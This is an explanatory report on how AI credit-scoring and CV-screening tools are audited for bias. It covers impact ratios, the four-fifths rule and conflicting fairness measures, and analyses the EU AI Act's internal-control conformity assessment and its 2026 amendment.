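# Conformity assessment and audits of AI in lending and hiring: what they can and cannot verify

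## What is being audited, and what is an audit?

Banks use credit-scoring models to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Employers use screening tools to sort CVs, rank candidates and score interviews. Both kinds of system can repeat past discrimination or misjudge people, and a rejected applicant usually cannot find out. Lawmakers have responded by requiring checks. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, and US bank supervisors expect banks to test their own models. The EU duties for lending and hiring systems apply only from 2 December 2027, so most evidence of how these checks work in practice comes from New York, bank supervision and individual investigations.

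*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit, roughly, as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. This definition is broad enough to cover both an engineer spending an afternoon with a spreadsheet and a year-long government inspection. To judge the value of an audit, a reader has to know who the auditor was, what they examined, and what they measured.

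### From application to decision

Developers of a credit-scoring model start from records of past borrowers. For each borrower, they take what the lender knew at the time of application (income, existing debts, missed payments) and the outcome, usually whether the borrower defaulted. They then fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the earlier information. When someone new applies, the lender adds their credit history to the application, the formula turns this information into a score, and software compares the score with a cut-off.

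The lender decides what happens once a model has produced a score. Open Risk Manual's *Cut-Off Score*, an entry in an online reference work on risk management, distinguishes a "hard" cut-off, where comparing the score with the threshold settles the case, from one that prompts staff to take some other action. A bank might, for instance, approve everyone above 700, refuse everyone below 600 and have a loan officer read the files in between. FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for the examiners of a US bank supervisor, describes models that come from a scoring company or from the bank's own staff. In either case, the bank decides where in its process to use the scores and sets a cut-off to suit its appetite for risk. The manual is nearly twenty years old and models have grown more complicated since, but someone still has to decide how to use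 the scores.

A CV-screening tool works in much the same way, but with messier inputs. The software extracts job titles, dates and skills from the text and compares them with the job description, or with the records of people the employer has hired or rated highly. It then gives the candidate a score or a place in a ranking. *Select Issues* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), lists several related tools: chatbots that reject candidates who lack a set qualification, video software that evaluates facial expressions and speech, and games that produce a "job fit" score.

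The cut-off is often harder to see in hiring than in lending. A chatbot that rejects applicants has an explicit cut-off, but a ranked list may not. A recruiter who receives 400 ranked applications and reads only the first 50 has still set a cut-off at the fiftieth, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision.

People intervene at more points than the phrase "automated decision" suggests. They choose which past records to use and which outcome the model should predict. They set the cut-off, read the borderline files and overrule the score when they disagree with it. They may also intervene after the decision. The World Bank's *Screening and approving customer* notes that EU data protection law lets people who face a purely automated decision obtain human intervention and contest the result. Any of these people can add or remove bias. "The system" might therefore mean the formula alone, the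 formula with its cut-off, or the whole process including the recruiter, and an audit of one does not cover the others. In *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 analysis of New York's bias audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues regard audits of a hiring tool in isolation as incomplete because candidates typically meet several connected tools and human decision-makers.

### Who builds it, who uses it, who checks it

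The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both. An employer that licenses a CV scanner is only a deployer, and responsibility is then harder to assign, because the provider knows how the tool works while the deployer knows who applied and what happened to them. Under US employment law, according to EEOC guidance, an employer may be liable for a vendor's discriminatory tool even if the vendor wrongly assured the employer that the tool did not discriminate.

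Four kinds of assessor examine AI systems in lending and hiring. The provider can assess its own system. It has the best access to the code and the training data, and the most to lose from a bad result. A customer can assess a product before or after buying it, though in practice this may amount to sending the vendor questions. The EEOC guidance suggests asking, for example, whether the vendor has checked if the tool selects some groups at much lower rates, and what standard it used to judge the difference. The provider or deployer can also pay an outside auditor, under a contract that fixes the scope of the work. A regulator can investigate using legal powers that don't depend on the company's consent.

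Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not, and their third-party group includes journalists, non-profits and regulators. Other writers use these terms differently, so it is safer to ask who paid for the audit and who controlled access. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) base the distinction on conflicts of interest. They count even outside contractors' work as self-assessment unless robust safeguards protect the contractors' independence.

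It also matters whether auditors test the model themselves, by querying it or analysing its results directly, or review evidence that the client has produced. Lam and colleagues, who work for or with an audit firm, base their own method on reviewing the client's evidence. They argue that auditors who run the tests lack the distance to judge them, though they grant that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. The argument about distance has some merit, but reading only the client's evidence has a considerable drawback, because the auditor may never learn that the client left out inconvenient records.

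Timing also affects what evidence an assessor can use. An assessor can test a system on past or invented cases before its release, or examine how it affected real applicants afterward.

### What the numbers measure

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, which is 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men, who have the highest rate.

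The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for that ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal bodies. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for a disproportionate harm to one group. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

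A result that one person could change calls for caution, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, because chance could explain it. In the example, with 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in six if the tool had no tendency to favour either sex. If 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women went through instead, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times.

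Auditors who rely on the ratio alone can therefore miss real differences and raise false alarms. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated selection among groups with no underlying difference and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact.

The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose the employer in the example has fewer interview slots and raises the cut-off, so that only 20 men and 12 women pass. The tool, the applicants and their scores are the same, but the impact ratio has fallen to 0.6. A provider that reports a ratio for its product has assumed a cut-off that its customers may not use. If the tool only produces scores, someone has to pick a cut-off before calculating a rate; New York's law uses the median score.

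The impact ratio for a screening tool can differ from the ratio for the whole hiring process. If interviewers then hire ten men and ten women from the applicants the tool passed, men and women who applied had the same chance of being hired. The ratio for the whole process is 1, but an auditor who examined only the tool would still report 0.8. Under the "bottom line" approach in the 1978 guidelines, agencies usually don't pursue the separate parts of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact.

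Selection rates leave out whether the tool chose well. For that an auditor needs to count errors. A false positive is a person whom the tool selects and who then fails at the job or defaults on the loan. A false negative is a person whom it rejects and who would have done well. (Credit modellers often treat default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two labels, so the convention is worth checking in any report.)

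A tool's impact ratio does not show whether it misses capable people more often in one group than in another. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. If 60 of the men and 60 of the women could do the job, and the tool selects 45 of these men and 38 of these women, it misses 15 capable men and 22 capable women, which suggests that it is worse at recognising capable women. If instead 60 men and 48 women could do the job, and the tool selects 45 and 36 of them, it misses a quarter of the capable people in each group. An auditor cannot tell from the selection rates which case is true. The employer may not know either, since it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

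### A rule of thumb and a legal test

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a rule or tool that is neutral on its face. It differs from disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that called for neither.

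*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the statute's three-step legal test. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. An impact ratio is evidence on only part of the first step. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 may be lawful because it measures a skill the job requires, while a ratio of 0.85 may accompany an unlawful test if the gap is statistically significant and the test is unrelated to the job. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of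 thumb" and warns that complying with it might not be enough to show that a procedure is lawful.

How demanding the later steps are is now disputed. Under the EEOC guidance, a tool must evaluate skills for the particular job. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that selection procedures are presumptively job-related and that only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. It also calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional on the ground that they press employers to make decisions by race. Its opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that final action is projected for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines and would outlast them.

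The rules for lending have changed more. A federal rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports. An auditor could have calculated the same impact ratio for a lender's personal loans in June and in August, but the federal rule for judging it had changed.

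### Four claims an audit might support

People who cite an audit may have any of four quite different claims in mind:

- The required documents and processes exist.
- The system met a stated test on stated data.
- The system performs that way in actual use.
- Its use is lawful and fair.

An auditor can establish that documents and processes exist for the screening tool by finding a testing policy, a test report and a person responsible for both, without learning whether the tests were any good. Anyone with the same records can check that the tool scored 0.8 on these 200 applications by repeating the calculation. Whether it performs that way in use depends on next year's applicants, the cut-off this employer sets and what its recruiters do with the list. Whether the tool is lawful also depends on whether it is job-related and what alternatives are available, and selection rates contain no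 information about either. Judging whether it is fair requires choosing between standards that can conflict, and that choice can't be settled by measurement.

Meeting one item on the list does not imply meeting the others. A lender can keep immaculate files and run a poor model, or run a good model and have no files. But auditors are drawn to the items at the top of the list. Lam and colleagues sensibly want audit criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the evidence available, and criteria about missing documents or ratios meet that standard far more easily than a criterion of fairness does.

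Readers tend to think a check supports a stronger claim than it does. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when New York's law took effect, one news outlet presented it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law requires employers to publish ratios and sets no minimum for them. The rest of this report therefore examines which of the four claims each kind of check can support, beginning with the EU's conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most of these systems.

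## What does the EU AI Act require of these systems?

The AI Act's method comes from product safety law. A toy maker checks its product against legal requirements, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the box. The authorities mostly get involved later, if at all. The Act requires the provider of a CV-ranking or credit-scoring system to do much the same.

No provider of a hiring or credit system has had to complete the Act's conformity assessment yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It came into force six days before most of the duties for these systems were due to apply and postponed them until 2 December 2027.

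### Which systems count as high-risk

The strict duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that put a system in that class. Point 4 covers employment. It includes software for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also includes software that employers use on existing staff, for instance to decide promotions or monitor performance. Point 5(b) covers software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score. It does not cover scores for companies or software for detecting financial fraud. The fraud exception matters to applicants because they are also turned away when a bank blocks their application as suspicious.

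The software must also be an "AI system". According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, not every automated decision tool is one. The main test in the Act's definition is whether the system infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs (the full text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A chatbot that rejects anyone without a set qualification may well fail that test if a person wrote the rule by hand. A points table that a statistician fitted to past loans is harder to classify, because software derived the weights from data but now only adds them up.

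Some systems on the list can still escape. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the classification rule, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
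- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The same article removes most of this exemption for scoring tools, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring and candidate ranking very likely fit this definition. That leaves the exemption for software that does peripheral tasks without evaluating applicants, such as finding duplicate applications or converting CVs to a common format.

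A ranking tool also can't use the exemption just because a recruiter makes the final decision. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a system that ranks jobseekers for vacancies at an employment agency. Caseworkers use the rankings, and may rely on them heavily when there are many applications. The Commission concludes that the system cannot use the exemption, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. Harder cases will depend on the Commission's guidelines. It published a draft on 19 May 2026, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports, more than three months after the deadline in the Act.

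The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning before it sells the system, give that document to a national authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database. Under the 2026 amendment, the provider still names the condition it relies on in the database entry, but no longer summarises its grounds or lists the countries where the system is available. EU lawmakers justified the cut as a way to reduce costs, while calling registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Outsiders will be able to see that a vendor considers its CV tool to perform a narrow procedural task, but the entry won't include the vendor's reasons.

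### What the provider has to build and write down

Articles 9 to 15 set out the substantive requirements, and Article 17 also requires the company to operate in a way that keeps the system compliant.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
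| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; look for biases likely to cause discrimination, and take measures against them |
| 11, technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance before the system goes on sale, and keep it up to date |
| 12, logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
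| 13, instructions for use | Tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand, override and stop it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of each, and declare the level of accuracy in the instructions |
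| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data handling, monitoring and incident reports, and set out who is responsible for what |

Under Article 10, a firm that sells a CV-ranking tool trained on its customers' past decisions must ask whether those customers' applicants resemble the people the tool will rank, and whether the recruiters who made the decisions favoured some groups. Article 9 requires the firm to choose a measure of success and a pass mark before it runs the tests. Under Annex IV, the firm's technical file must include the metrics it used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts, dated and signed test reports, and the accuracy it expects the tool to have for specific groups of people.

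The file is demanding, and a firm that completes it honestly will know far more about its product than it could learn from an impact ratio. But none of these articles sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, and the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The firm chooses the metric and the passing threshold, with help from harmonised standards once those exist.

Since the amendment, small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up, may supply the technical documentation in a simplified form that the Commission is to design. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management. Many hiring vendors are start-ups, so the design of the Commission's form may determine how much evidence about bias their files contain.

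### Conformity assessment, step by step

Article 43(2) puts all the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, and therefore all hiring and credit systems on the list, on the route called internal control. No outside assessor takes part. The provider's checks fill just three sentences in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, a reproduction of the legal text, and three formal steps follow them:

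1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, including those in Articles 9 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance.
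5. It affixes the CE mark, digitally if it supplies the system digitally.
6. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.

The provider must keep the declaration of conformity for ten years and show it to national authorities on request, as the online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explains. It may sell the system or put it into use only after registering.

The assessment depends mostly on the second step, in which Annex VI requires the provider to examine the information in the file but not to run the system again. The testing has to happen earlier, under Articles 9 and 15, so the assessment can be no better than the tests the provider chose to run and record. If the CV firm tested its tool on last year's applicants to three German employers, its assessment can confirm that the test took place and that the tool reached the firm's own pass mark. The firm will learn little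 from this about how the tool ranks applicants in Portugal, or what happens when a customer interviews only the top 2%. Of the four claims an audit might support, internal control can easily support the first, and can support the second if the file is good.

The declaration has legal force, because a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Some of the evidence should also become public, because the database entry for a high-risk hiring or credit system includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. In those instructions, the provider must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. How much the public learns about bias will depend on how often providers consider it appropriate to report performance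 by group. The technical file stays with the company unless an authority asks for it.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only ones in Annex III for which the Act provides an outside assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out two routes for them, internal control or an assessment with a notified body. A provider may choose internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Under the second route, described in Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can access the training and test data where relevant, and demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and it carries out periodic audits during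 that time.

A lender could not get a third-party conformity assessment of its credit model under the Act. Only bodies that a state has designated for the relevant type of system may carry out these assessments, and the list of type codes that the 2026 amendment added to the Act covers biometric systems and regulated products, but not hiring or credit. The lender could still pay an outside auditor, but the auditor's report would not replace the lender's own conformity assessment.

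According to the recitals of the 2024 Act, internal control is suitable at least for an initial phase because professional certifiers have limited experience in this field. Under Article 43(6), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the Commission may later subject hiring and credit systems to all or part of the notified-body procedure, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It can hardly have much evidence on the first point before 2028.

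### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose a lender assesses a scorecard for credit cards and re-fits it every quarter on newer loans. If the original file described the re-fitting and how the lender would keep the model compliant, the quarterly updates do not trigger a new assessment. If the lender starts using the scorecard for mortgages, it has changed the purpose and must assess the scorecard again. A provider can therefore make many later changes without a new assessment if it plans for them in the original file. That is sensible for routine maintenance, but an assessment from 2028 might cover a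 model whose weights have all changed by 2030.

If the applicants change while the model stays the same, the model's accuracy may fall. The Act does not count this drift as a modification of the system and leaves it to monitoring.

A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs would probably become a provider in the third way. It would then have to meet every requirement in the table above, for a system whose training data it has never seen. The amended Article 25 obliges the original provider to help in such cases with documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing. This obligation doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned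 into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can presumably specify this in its terms of use, which would leave the employer without the information it needs to carry out its duties.

### After the sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The 2024 text required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can tailor the plan to their organisation. As a result, plans from different providers may be harder to compare.

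For a hiring tool, most of the data the provider needs is in its customers' hands. The Act does give deployers duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists. They must:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it;
- make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
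- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where they control them;
- tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, and, before using one in the workplace, tell the affected workers and their representatives.

Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

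None of these duties requires an employer to calculate selection rates or compare outcomes between groups. The provider must look for bias but often lacks the outcome data, which the deployer holds without any explicit duty to check it for bias. A good monitoring plan could close this gap by having deployers send results back to the provider. It is unclear whether providers will insist on that, or whether employers will agree to share evidence that might expose them to discrimination claims. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for checking outcomes, since a lender may wait a year or more to find out who defaults.

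Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a screening tool should count. But this discrimination is harder to notice than an injury caused by a factory robot. If a tool wrongly rejects a few more women than men each week, every individual case looks normal, and a company will find the problem only if it compares the groups.

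Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, this applies to public authorities and to anyone who uses a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. It also applies to private companies that provide public services. A bank therefore has to assess its credit-scoring system and a city council has to assess its recruitment software, but an ordinary private employer using the same software does not. The Act gives no obvious reason for treating rejected borrowers and rejected job applicants differently.

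The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the authority. The deployer can do all of this without measuring anything. After the amendment, it may also reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment it has often had to write anyway, and the Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. This saves work, but it also makes it easier to complete the assessment without thinking again about the people affected.

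### What the authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, have powers to examine a system much more closely than internal control requires. Article 74 entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess whether the system conforms and have exhausted the other ways of testing it or found them insufficient. With the data and a working copy of the system, an authority could repeat the provider's tests and add its own.

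The authority that might protect an applicant depends on the system. The financial supervisor will normally oversee a bank's credit model. The AI Office supervises hiring tools that a model developer has built on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises systems embedded in very large online platforms, which include LinkedIn. National market surveillance authorities supervise the remaining hiring tools.

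Bodies that enforce equality law can see the documents too. Since the amendment, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination took place, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. Under the Act, a third party with no stake in the product is most likely to measure bias directly through such a test. The test depends on someone first suspecting discrimination and on the authority having staff who can run it.

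### Sensitive data and the search for bias

A provider can compare outcomes between groups only if it knows who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A provider can therefore compare its results for men and women under ordinary data protection rules, but needs a special legal basis to do the same for ethnic groups.

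Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this basis to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. European Union lawmakers reasoned that deployers can cause bias too. The permission already applies, ahead of the duties it is meant to support, so a provider can lawfully start looking for ethnic bias well before December 2027.

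The company may process these data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must limit reuse, control and document access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not transmit the data to other parties or give them access. Read literally, that last condition makes it awkward to bring in an outside auditor, who would have to work without the records that matter most for an audit of ethnic bias.

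A vendor with permission to use ethnicity data also has to obtain it. Few CVs state the applicant's ethnicity, so the vendor would have to ask people for it or find another lawful source. Article 4a expressly states that it creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for systems outside the high-risk class. The amendment removes a legal obstacle for companies that wanted to check for bias, but changes little for other companies.

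### Dates, and the systems already in use

The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June, and the new dates took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The original date for high-risk hiring and credit systems, now superseded |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
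| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The delay formally covers the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover the article on conformity assessment, which is in a different part of the Act, but that article has no systems to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The recitals extend this exemption to every copy of the same type and model. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a CV screener in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the unchanged product to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers,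 so a private employer using the old screener would also be exempt from the duties in Article 26, such as telling applicants about it. The exemption ends in 2030 for public authorities but has no end date for private lenders and employers.

The size of this gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update software constantly, so many old systems may lose their exemption within a year or two. Customers may also refuse to buy a product without a CE mark. But providers have a reason to leave ageing models alone, even though these are the most likely to drift, because improving them could trigger the full set of duties.

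### The case for the delay, and against it

European Union lawmakers gave two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards and guidance that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason and endangered the rules' effective start. The record on standards supports their account. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and that the bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

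This argument is fairly strong, particularly where providers assess their own systems. If the duties had applied in August 2026, each provider would have chosen its own measures of bias and accuracy, with little to guide it, and then certified that it had met them. A buyer comparing two products with CE marks could not have assumed that they had passed similar tests.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's real faults are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly buy the EU time. For hiring and credit, Raposo is right that little of substance has changed. A provider will face almost the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026, apart from easier paperwork for smaller firms and wider permission to use sensitive data. But the requirements aren't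 necessarily excessive. Much of the work involved is testing the product, looking for discrimination and recording the results, which a careful lender or vendor would want to do anyway.

The opposite objection is that the delay harms applicants. They wait another sixteen months, and any system launched in that time can stay outside the regime until its provider redesigns it, because the exemption for older systems now runs from the later date. This is hard to reconcile with the recitals, according to which the amendment does not reduce the level of protection. In the meantime, applicants keep their rights under data protection and equality law but lose the testing and record-keeping that might have shown whether anyone had infringed those rights.

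Whether the extra time will be enough depends largely on the standards. By late October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the one on quality management and were still developing the rest.

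## Who decides what counts as fair or accurate enough?

The AI Act does not set numerical thresholds for "appropriate" accuracy or acceptable bias, which leaves technical standards and providers to define them. A single fairness threshold would have been hard to write anyway, because several reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one another, and anyone setting a threshold must first decide which ones to give up.

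### One tool, judged four ways

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups applying for a job. In the first group 50 are qualified, and in the second 20. Suppose a screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to. It then selects 45 people from the first group (40 qualified, 5 not) and 24 from the second (16 qualified, 8 not). Researchers have names for four ways of comparing these results:

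| Measure | What it compares | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 45% | 24% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The vendor can truthfully say that qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group, while a critic can point out that the impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53, far below four-fifths. A recruiter may notice that one in three people selected from the second group is unqualified, compared with one in nine from the first, and start to discount the tool's recommendations for the second group.

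A perfect tool would select 50 and 20 people, for an even lower impact ratio of 0.4, so this tool's mistakes raise its ratio. To reach 0.8 while still selecting 45 people from the first group, the vendor would have to select 36 from the second, of whom at least 16 would be unqualified. It could instead still select 24 people from the second group and only 30 from the first, but then it would turn away at least 20 of the first group's 50 qualified applicants.

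That argument against equal selection rates assumes that we know who is qualified. In Napolitano's example, the second group has faced discrimination and so appears less often among past successful hires. If biased managers produced the records, perhaps 35 people in that group could do the job, and a tool that matches the records will miss many of them. Much of the disagreement over fairness measures is about whether to trust the records. People who distrust them have good reason to look at selection rates, while people who trust them will care more about errors.

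### Why a better model does not remove the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that no amount of engineering will equalise all the error measures in most realistic cases. The proof rests on an identity that holds within any group:

share of unqualified people selected = q / (1 − q) × (1 − r) / r × s

Here q is the share of the group that is qualified, r is the share of selected people who are qualified, and s is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects. For the first group, q is 0.5, r is 0.89 and s is 0.8, which gives the 10% in the table. If the vendor wants the same r and s in the second group, where q is 0.2, the formula gives 2.5%. The tool would have to select unqualified people at four times the rate in the first group as in the second.

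The conflict arises when the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified and the tool selects both qualified and unqualified people. If selected people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, the groups must differ in the share of qualified people rejected, the share of unqualified people selected, or both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, which is closer to how credit models work. In lending terms, they considered three conditions:

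- The scores are calibrated in each group: of the borrowers to whom the model gives a 10% risk of default, 10% do default.
- Borrowers who go on to repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Borrowers who go on to default have the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or if the groups default at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds.

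The conflict is small when groups have similar default rates, as lenders sometimes find. If 50 people in the first group and 45 in the second were qualified, the screening tool above would have an impact ratio of 0.92, and 89% of those it selected from the first group and 87% from the second would be qualified. Few people would object to gaps that small. A provider that cites the impossibility results to excuse a large gap should therefore show how much the groups' default or qualification rates differ.

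Accuracy has a similar problem, even without comparing groups. The tool classifies 85 people correctly in the first group and 88 in the second, so it is slightly more accurate overall for the second group, even though its recommendations are less reliable there. A tool that rejected everyone in the second group would still be 80% accurate for that group. In lending, if 3% of applicants would default, a model that approved everyone would be 97% accurate but useless. Whether an accuracy figure is "appropriate" depends on which errors the provider counted and how serious each one is.

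### How a technical standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard turns broad legal requirements into technical instructions. For AI, the Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard and puts it out to public enquiry. Once the standards bodies finish the text, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

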